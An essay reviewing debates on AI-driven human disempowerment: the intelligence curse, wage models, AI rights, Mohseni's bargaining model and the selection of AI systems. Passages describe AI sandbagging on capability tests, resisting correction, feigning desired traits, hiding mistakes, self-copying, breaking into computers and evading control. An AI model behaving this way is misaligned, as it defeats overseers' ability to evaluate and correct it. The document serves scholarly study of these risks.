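The government of an oil-rich country can raise money without much help from its people, so such countries offer a partial test of whether governments serve their people because they need them. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could do to rich countries what oil has done to some poor ones. If machines produce most of the wealth, powerful people gain more by investing in machines than by paying for other people's schools and hospitals. *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly predicts that states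 funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure their citizens are represented.

Equatorial Guinea fits this description. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but much of the population remained poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. Oil may have preserved his rule, but he took power long before the boom.

Comparisons between many countries give mixed results. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for other differences. He found some evidence that their governments used low taxes and generous spending to reduce demand for democracy, and spent more on internal security.

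Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They followed individual countries over periods reaching back as far as 1800, rather than comparing oil states with other countries, and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and started to keep most of the profits. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, and a government that taxed or owned AI companies heavily would be in a similar position.

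Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't have to corrupt a government. It was a stable democracy before it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969, and has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Botswana became rich in diamonds soon after independence and has held regular elections ever since. But both governments still need their people. Most Norwegians work and pay taxes, and withdrawals from the fund cover only a minority of public spending. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a state whose citizens had no work to withhold.

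Qatar doesn't fully support either side. Its citizens, roughly a tenth of the population, receive free health care and well-paid government jobs, although the economy hardly depends on their labour. Migrants do most of the work and have far fewer rights. So people who aren't needed can live very well, and being needed does not guarantee good treatment, especially for workers who are easy to replace. But Qatari citizens don't have much say over how the country is run, which is one of the outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

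### Would owners and officials keep control?

An early reply, Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), doubts that humans were ever in control. It also notes that any individual would be helpless if everyone else ganged up on them, with or without AI, but people rarely collude on that scale. AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude either. Ownership of AI may also be widely spread, since people can copy advanced models cheaply.

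This argument is persuasive against a worldwide conspiracy of machines, but gradual disempowerment doesn't need one. The fish farmers ruined their lake without colluding, and a thousand companies that each replace their staff to save money can ruin workers' influence in the same way. The point about ownership is harder to answer.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI did all the work and received no wages, people as a whole would still receive all of the economy's income, because the owners are people. If workers had received 60 per cent of income and owners 40 per cent, the owners would now receive 100 per cent. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Human owners would also decide what to buy, and so what kinds of culture were worth producing.

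The essay makes a similar argument about government. A few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they could learn that they were about to lose power and agree to prevent it. A small group would therefore probably hold most of the power. The essay guesses that a future in which AI is well aligned but everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

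In the discussion below the essay, Kulveit responded that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. People who live on investments or benefits rely on the state more than people who can also earn a wage. Another participant, replying on his behalf, added that a worker who loses her savings can still eat, while a pensioner who loses his pension may not.

Kulveit also doubts that formal authority is the same as power. English kings once had a large say in how customs duties were set and spent. Officials still collect the duties in His Majesty's name, but he has almost no influence over their rates or use. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud gives a related example in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth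 it created.

One reader of the essay objected that the way kings lost power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, James II fled an invading army, and later kings had seen what happened to Louis XVI. The objection is fair, although England's aristocrats lost much of their economic importance without a revolution.

Another disagreement is about whom a government's AI systems would serve. Kulveit argues that if they served the state as an institution, politicians might end up approving decisions they had no real power to change, and that if the systems served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that officials would see this coming and change the systems' goals. That seems likely where one person can give the order and expects to benefit from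 it, but less likely where the officials of several countries would each fall behind by acting alone.

On culture, Kulveit rejects the assumption that people have fixed preferences and use their money to satisfy them. As an example, he says that people with very little money in India and Pakistan influence Elon Musk's opinions through anonymous accounts on X. The essay answers that people would still own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners who are paid for attention may be happy to publish whatever attracts it, as social media companies already do.

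The essay also tries to make the best case for the paper's conclusion. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries. Their systems don't seek power, but they pass on only a tiny share of what they produce to their users and use more than 99 per cent for worthless purposes of their own. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. Those who object cannot agree on a remedy, and most people come to believe that nothing is wrong. The essay describes this scenario as coherent but unlikely, because AI systems that were not hostile could help people fix the fault.

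The critics are right that the paper does not show how every person would lose power if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, likewise concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative. But the two sides partly agree, since *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose most of their influence while a small elite kept theirs. Whether that elite stays in charge may matter little to everyone else.

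They also disagree about whether handing decisions over to AI would be bad. The essay compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and suggests that well-aligned AI might govern much better than people do. People might then be well looked after but have no say over their future, like the subjects of a benevolent dictator.

### How far has substitution gone?

So far, AI has replaced a small share of workers. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is about 0.13 per cent of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States.

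The count misses jobs lost when companies stop hiring or do not replace people who leave. It may also include layoffs that companies blame on AI but make for other reasons. Goldman estimated in June, using its own model, that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for any jobs it created there.

The layoffs have not risen steadily either. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 per cent of all cuts that month. In October it recorded only 1,265, the lowest figure of the year.

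A quarter of American business establishments now use AI, including more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing. Many probably use it alongside their staff. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026), Wilkins cites a report by the software company ActivTrak, which found that people who used AI at work worked 90 minutes a day longer than those who did not. This doesn't show that AI caused the longer hours, but it suggests that people who use AI still have plenty of work to do.

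Hiring in America is weak. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000. Goldman finds that, outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth, most clearly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. But construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their usual trend, though most of these jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

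Larger job losses may come later. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and expects companies to delay many of the layoffs until a recession (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026).

None of these figures measures influence. Customers and owners could keep full control of a company that dismissed half its staff, and managers could start approving whatever an AI system recommended without anyone losing a job.

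The share of government revenue that comes from people's incomes is one measure of how much governments still need people. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in about four-fifths of federal revenue, so the government is far from depending on the profits of AI companies. Economists could also track how much of the economy's output goes into building more AI instead of things that people use. Annual American investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, according to Goldman, an increase equal to 2.1 per cent of national income. Most of this spending is still meant to serve human customers, but it would be a warning sign if AI investment took up a growing share of output without a matching benefit to them.

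Explicit control needs a different test. An agency that accepts 98 per cent of an AI system's recommendations might have stopped checking them, or the recommendations might be good. To find out, auditors could secretly add 100 flawed recommendations to the real ones and count how many the officials reject. If officials caught 90 one year and only 30 five years later, they would have lost much of their control, even if they had all kept their jobs.

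## Could people who are no longer needed still protect their share?

Several writers think people could still do well even if automation continues until no company or government needs anyone's work. People's work might keep some value, they might live on property they own, the law might protect them, or AI systems might have no reason to disturb them.

### Jobs that AI could do better

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day beat humans at every task, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because time he spends typing is time he can't spend making deals.

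Smith imagines that one gigaflop of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

The argument requires a limit on AI that does not also apply to people. Smith thinks computing power is such a limit, because human brains don't run on chips and chip factories are becoming more expensive. But people need energy too, and if companies can turn more of it into more AI, they might bid up its price until people can't afford food. Horses were still good at pulling things after the car arrived, but people had more profitable uses for the city land that stables took up. Smith added a note when he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the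 age of AI* in 2026, saying that the real economic danger was AI using up land and energy and calling for laws to limit how much of them data centres can take.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good pay. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. In Smith's example, the doctor does a fifth of what a gigaflop does in the same appointment. If computing became so plentiful that an extra gigaflop was worth only $50, a fifth of one could do her hour's work for $10, and nobody would pay her more than that. Smith replies that a richer society will always find more valuable uses for computing, so the value of computing will keep rising however much of it there is.

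### What the work would pay

Economic models support only half of that reply. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, and "supplementary" if it doesn't, such as hospitality. AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. An hour of human work is then worth the cost of the computing power it saves. Supplementary work pays no better, because employers would automate it if it did. The value of a unit of computing power settles at a fixed level, so Smith is right that it never falls to zero, but it doesn't rise for ever either.

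Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to expand. Once there is 99 times as much computing as needed to replicate all human work, wages make up 1 per cent of income. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations per second, while all human brains together perform at most about 10²⁸.

He also proves that total wages would be no lower than they were before AI, although some workers would earn less. If total wages were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. But the proof assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. If land and energy were also scarce, workers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

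Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, conclude that wages "collapse" once machines can do everything. In their model, production requires many different tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Automation at first raises wages, because machines produce plenty of everything except the things that still require people. But workers then crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, until an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. If there are K units of machinery and L of labour, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

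K / (K + L)

One of their cases has ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Their formulas give these results, with output and wages both starting at 1:

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall back to where they began as automation advances another nine percentage points. The two models' results are therefore more alike than the word "collapse" suggests, since in both, workers end up with at least what they could earn without the machines. But people in rich countries already earn far more than that, thanks to earlier automation, so their wages could still fall a long way. The drop would also be hard to predict from wage data, because pay is highest shortly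 before it.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, when AI took 20 years to master every task, wages grew slightly and then collapsed before the 20 years were up. When it took five years, they collapsed after about three. Wages can rise for ever if some tasks always require people and investment keeps pace with automation. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for humans. But when Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that received a tenth of all income, wages peaked after about ten years and no longer exceeded the return on machines after 25, even though tasks for humans never ran out. Land, energy and raw materials are therefore the weak point in the case for human wages, as Smith's exception and the gap in Restrepo's proof also show.

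### Living on property

Restrepo observes, much as Caplan did, that whatever lowers wages by making land scarce also raises rents, but higher rents help only people who own land. Restrepo suggests that governments could pay everyone an income, or treat computing as a public resource and share its earnings. Either policy depends on a government that still has a reason to look after its citizens.

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argues that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than whether they share human values. He compares this to choosing a country to retire to, where a pensioner needs neighbours who respect her property but needn't mind much what else they believe. He thinks that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, human savings could let people live comfortably in a very rich world.

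Shared law matters to this argument because robots that seized human property would weaken a rule that also protected their own. But a legal system can protect most owners and still exclude some. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant, since they could not recover a loan from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. The seizures harmed the whole country's trade, as Hanson's reasoning would predict, but the Inquisition continued them.

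### Trade instead of conflict

To protect people, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Under present law, an AI whose goals differ from its owner's can expect the owner to switch it off or retrain it, which gives it a reason to attack first. People can foresee this, so they also have a reason to attack first.

In one illustration, if one side attacks while the other remains peaceful, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A single trade under an enforceable contract earns each side 3, but they can keep trading. After 1,667 trades each has 5,001, which is more than either could have gained by attacking.

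This sum gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the impatience is slight. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than the value of attacking. Peace is worth more only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent per trade. Patient parties that traded every day could meet this condition. But the same calculation applies if trades lose value because people have less and less to offer.

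Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if human work became worthless to AI, but they expect comparative advantage to delay this. For example, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so it could spend its own time on mathematics. They concede that such an AI could copy itself instead, in which case time would not limit it.

They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and one review found that about twice as many studies link trade between countries to peace as find the opposite. In these cases, however, each side still had something the other wanted.

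Barnett (2024) makes a similar argument for giving AI systems legal rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He thinks most AI systems with unusual goals would have no reason to harm people if they could pursue those goals openly. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips could buy them rather than risk being shut down for stealing them. One commenter replied that a negotiated peace can amount to extortion. As war became less risky for the AI systems and people had less to offer, the terms would get worse, until people were offered only a painless death in return for not resisting, which both sides would still prefer to war.

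### What a bargain guarantees

The commenter's scenario is extreme, but the logic is right, and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni has built a formal model around it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when people and AI can have what biologists call a mutualism, a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. The two sides divide one unit of resources. Four quantities matter most:

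- The human share, x, is the fraction of the resources that people receive.
- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. It runs from 0 to 1.
- The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its own goal it achieves with each unit of resources.
- The AI's alignment, α, is the weight it gives to the welfare of people in general, with the remaining weight on its own goal. It also runs from 0 to 1.

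Human welfare is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. AI makes people more productive. If s rises to 10, they need a share of only 0.1 to be as well off as before.

If talks fail, people could end up worse off than before AI, because they could lose a conflict or AI systems could outbid them for land and energy. Suppose failure would halve their earlier welfare to 0.32, and that they need a share of 0.05 to keep doing the work the AI depends on. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then offer them only that share, which gives them a welfare of 0.39. They would be right to accept, since refusing would leave them with less. The agreement is peaceful and voluntary, yet it leaves people 38 per cent worse off than if AI had never existed. This can happen even when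 the AI can't produce anything without them.

### When exchange is enough

An AI with no alignment gives people resources only in return for their help. If its independence is 0.8, it can produce 80 per cent of its full output alone, so it gains from any deal that gives people less than a fifth of the resources. People need a tenth, so any share between a tenth and a fifth leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other.

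At an independence of θ = 0.95, the AI would give up at most 0.05, which is less than people need. Both sides can benefit from a deal only if 1 − θ is greater than the share people need, so with s = 10, independence must be below 0.9. The AI's capability doesn't change this limit, because it multiplies what the AI can produce with people and without them by the same factor.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI's output. Once the AI is fully independent, they would have to threaten to destroy more than 10 per cent of what it could produce. If people could destroy 20 units, that would be 20 per cent of the total for an AI that could produce 100 units, but only 2 per cent for one that could produce 1,000.

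The two sides may not reach a deal that benefits both, even when one is possible. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides was available without alignment in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining led to one in only 37 per cent. In the rest, the AI was strong enough to push people below their earlier welfare. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't measure how likely either outcome is.

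### How much alignment would people need?

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't threaten it, any resources it leaves them must come from its concern for their welfare. Leaving them a share of 0.1 costs the AI 0.1κ of its own goal and gives people a welfare of 0.63. The AI does better by its own measure only if 0.63α is greater than 0.1κ(1 − α). Its alignment must therefore be above

0.1κ / (0.1κ + 0.63)

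| Capability | Output given up | Minimum alignment | Minimum if human productivity keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

These are minimums for any kind of bargaining. An AI with all the bargaining power would need 0.21, 0.73 and 0.96.

The last column shows that the minimum alignment depends heavily on human productivity. If s rises from 10 to 1,000 while capability rises from 1 to 100, people need only a thousandth of the resources at the end. The AI still gives up 0.1 units of output, so the minimum alignment doesn't change.

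The required alignment also stops rising if the AI's goal can be satisfied. Suppose an AI wants only 100 units of something. With a capability of 1,000, it needs a tenth of the resources, so it can leave people another tenth and still get everything it wants. When Mohseni repeated his calculations with a goal whose value did not grow with capability, no case required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with about 42 per cent of cases when the value did grow.

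The figure of 0.94 should not be taken literally, because it depends on the units in which the model measures human welfare and the AI's output. Mohseni acknowledges this and claims only that the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows if the AI's goals are insatiable. The formulas also cap human welfare at 1, while the AI's output can grow without limit. An insatiable AI therefore has to value people's limited benefit above an ever larger sacrifice of output.

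An AI may also have learnt to care about a proxy for human welfare. If only half of what it values in the proxy tracks actual welfare, a nominal alignment of 0.94 has the same effect as an alignment of 0.89.

### Promises and the decision to stop

People might accept a good agreement now and lose it once the AI becomes stronger. Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, people can halt development and keep the terms they have. If they let development continue, the two sides bargain again, and by then the AI is more capable and may also be more independent and better at bargaining. The AI can promise generous terms, but nothing will make it keep the promise, so people may halt development even when continuing could have benefited both sides.

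In Mohseni's numerical example, an AI with no alignment provoked such wasteful halts in 65 per cent of the possible futures. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 per cent, because the first agreement was better and people had more to lose. The problem disappeared only once alignment passed about 0.995. A binding commitment would also solve it, but the commitment would have to hold against an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments while people can still halt development.

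People also need to know when to halt AI development. If they would halt any highly capable AI based on its capability alone, then a capable AI benefits from failing capability tests, as long as hiding its ability has little downside and highly capable systems are not too common. This is true even of well-aligned systems, so catching an AI hiding its ability doesn't show that it is misaligned.

### Whose leverage?

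People do not bargain as a single group. Suppose AI systems need a mineral that ten countries can each supply. If one country asks for a high price, the systems can buy from another, and competition drives the price down until each country gets no more than it would without a deal. Hanson's copied lawyers bid down one another's wages in the same way. AI could therefore depend completely on the mineral without any of the ten countries gaining from it. The countries would have leverage only if they sold the mineral jointly, or if one of them controlled a chokepoint, meaning a supply that AI couldn't get elsewhere.

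In Mohseni's example of a chokepoint, 5 per cent of the population controls something AI needs, such as computing hardware. This elite stays better off than before, even with no alignment, until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to do so when independence is only 0.5. The results differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more if talks fail. When Mohseni gave the majority the same bargaining power and potential losses as the elite, it needed no alignment at an independence of 0.5. Controlling chips may therefore preserve human leverage over AI, but whether most people benefit depends on their power over whoever controls the chips.

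### Objections to the model

AI systems might offer people better terms if they competed for human help, but Mohseni argues that none would offer more than the help is worth. At an independence of 0.95, people would get at most 0.05 of the resources even if a thousand systems competed. Comparative advantage has the same limit, because it shows that people add something to the AI's output but not that what they add is worth more than the share they need to live as well as before.

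Another objection is that supporting people will take only a tiny share of a vast AI economy's resources. Mohseni agrees, and under his own formulas this can keep the alignment requirement low. But an AI that gives no weight to human welfare has no reason to give up even that share. There is also a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy that a person needs.

Mohseni considers a related objection from Barnett, that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, they are no worse off when talks fail. Mohseni accepts this too, but the danger is that an AI with insatiable goals would want people's land and energy, and could get both without violence by outbidding them.

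Being left alone might not be enough for people who also want a say over their future. Mohseni extends the model to people who value being able to correct the AI. Suppose they value this as much as consumption, and the AI's goal is otherwise fully met. The AI then accepts a 10 per cent chance of being corrected only if its alignment is at least 0.17, and a 90 per cent chance only if its alignment is at least 0.64. The better human oversight works, the more an AI with its own goals gives up by allowing it. This result doesn't require insatiable goals, but it assumes that no amount of extra consumption would make up for losing all control.

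Institutions meant to protect people whatever the AI values may still depend on alignment. If AI remains a tool, people have to bargain with whoever controls it, and alignment means how much those controllers care about everyone else. If the law has to restrain AI systems, something must enforce it after people have lost their leverage. Mohseni argues that this would be either another AI, whose alignment then matters, or a constraint built into the systems, which is a kind of alignment.

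That reply is less convincing against Hanson, because Mohseni's bargaining model mostly treats AI systems as a single party. A thousand AI systems that traded with one another would need property law for their own sake. If taking human property put that law at risk, the potential damage would grow with the AI economy, unlike the fixed damage that people could do by themselves. This would protect people only as long as the systems could not agree on a law that excluded them, as happened to the Inquisition's victims.

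### The assumptions behind the result

Mohseni assumes but does not prove that AI's independence will rise with its capability and that people's power to impose costs will not keep up. His conclusion that exchange cannot protect people indefinitely depends on both assumptions. If new kinds of work kept appearing that only people could do, independence might never reach 0.9.

For people to end up worse off than before AI, they must also lose something when talks fail. The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect further assumes that an AI's use for resources grows without limit compared with the benefit people get from them. This is the least certain of the four assumptions, since developers might be able to build systems whose goals can be satisfied. Building most systems this way would not be enough if the others could take over the resources the first group left unused.

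## Does selection favour AI systems that serve themselves?

Developers might build many AI systems that care about people, or whose goals are easy to satisfy. Those systems protect people only while they remain common. If systems that leave less for people spread faster, they will eventually replace the others, just as the settlers who put everything into expansion outnumbered those who took long holidays. Researchers have debated since 2023 whether AI development works this way.

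### Three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so natural selection can in principle act on software.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three conditions. Companies and armies want different systems for different jobs, which provides variation. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers modify existing systems or, when training new ones from scratch, reuse designs and data that worked before. Customers adopt some systems and abandon others, and rivals imitate the successful ones. Web browsers have already evolved this way. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft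 later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks also refers to the Price equation, which describes how quickly a trait spreads. If copies are faithful, one round of copying changes the average level of a trait z by

Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w is the number of copies each system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and the covariance measures how far the trait and the number of copies rise together. Suppose a quarter of AI systems break rules when doing so benefits them. If each rule-breaker leaves 1.2 copies and every other system leaves one, the formula gives an increase of 0.0375/1.05, which raises the rule-breakers' share from 25 per cent to 28.6 per cent. If developers delete enough rule-breakers that the group averages 0.6 copies each, the rule-breakers' share falls to 16.7 per cent. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, so we can tell from the conditions that some traits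 will spread, but not which ones.

### Selfishness without a motive

Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish traits, meaning traits that help a system to spread, often at others' expense. A system can be selfish in this sense without having a motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. The fluke doesn't know what it is doing. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over somebody's job often behaves selfishly in the same sense, without intending anything.

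That definition covers even a spreadsheet that replaces a clerk, so it takes a further argument to show that selection favours lying and power-seeking. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, and another telling its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable crimes. Suppose a crime earns $1 million and carries a one in ten chance of a $5 million fine. The agent gains $500,000 on average by committing it, and its owner can use the money to expand. With a fine of $20 million, the agent would lose $1 million on average, so even the second agent would obey the law.

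A system can also spread by merely appearing useful, or by becoming so embedded in a power grid or a person's life that nobody dares switch it off. Animals sometimes evolve to help others, mostly relatives or those who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would lead advanced AI to help people, who are not its relatives and may have little to offer in return. He concludes that a few careful developers can't solve the problem, because less considerate systems would outcompete theirs.

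### Breeding dogs and breeding AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets the conditions. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and they often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so ruthless selection here produces the opposite of selfishness. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

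They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents, changes are small, and nobody plans them. AI development is less Darwinian because companies take ideas from many rivals at once, their engineers make large changes on purpose and, above all, people decide which systems to release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing and making slightly different copies of itself.

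Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. Current AI systems pass this test, but that doesn't make them safe, because the result depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

A clever AI system might work out which traits its developers want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to have a reason to pretend, so pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, systems would also have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing. It is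 less reassuring if a system picks up a bad trait in another way, such as training on a flawed proxy, because selection could then preserve the trait if developers failed to notice it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They would expect selfish systems to evolve if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for money and computing power.

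### The dispute over "evolvable AI"

*Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026 by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), draws a similar distinction. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Under those conditions, even very simple digital organisms evolve to cheat and exploit one another, as happened in Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Müller and colleagues think AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

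They also think AI is harder to breed safely than animals are. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at escaping from the farm, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may help a system deceive people and escape their control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper. A system may not need great intelligence to do this, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any.

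Imperfect control can make matters worse by selecting for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million rogue programs are spreading online, and 1,000 of them can hide. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary programs but only half of those that can hide. The programs that can hide make up about 5 per cent of those left after one clean-up, and 71 per cent after two. Far fewer programs remain, but the survivors are harder to remove and can multiply again.

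Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs have not become harder to control. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with access to email and a bank account can affect whether people keep using it. Boudry is more persuasive about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues cite as a sign of change. In this system, coding agents rewrite themselves and produce offspring largely according to their scores on coding tests that people chose, so people still direct the selection.

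Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose files are public. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for holding users' attention or evading filters, and hostile groups may select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding rather than natural selection. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and their differing tastes led to variety rather than one dominant type. He compares AI built to capture attention with cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. His reply may settle whether the process is natural selection, but it does little to address the worry about crowding out, because deliberately designed products can still kill people, as cigarettes do.

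PNAS published a short version of Boudry's essay as a commentary, and the original authors responded in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For instance, 1,000 trials would have a 99 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, but that failure would happen about ten times a day in a system used a million times daily. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

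In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry points out that dog breeders judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But he and Friederich mention in their paper that breeders working this way sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. A similar fault in a popular AI system could harm far more people than a bad potato, because it could be repeated in millions of places at once.

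He also denies that language models really deceive anyone. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more offspring if the trick works, but he thinks a model's future spread doesn't depend at all on whether its lies succeed. That claim is too strong, because if a model hides its mistakes and earns higher ratings as a result, developers may keep that version and build the next one from it.

By this point the two sides agreed on much. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks somebody will probably release one anyway. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, while Müller and colleagues think human society could collapse.

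### When the breeders compete

Boudry and Friederich recognise that competition might force developers to breed systems that none of them wants, but they reply that aviation is highly competitive and has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators set standards, and courts make negligent airlines pay. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation.

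But airline customers have a reason to punish an unsafe airline because they are on the plane themselves. Customers have much less reason to punish a company for harming somebody else. The pricing software at German petrol stations was domesticated, since the stations chose it and it served them well, but drivers paid higher prices as a result. Competition between breeders can therefore produce AI systems that are safe for their owners and bad for everyone else, unless laws or courts make the owners pay for the harm.

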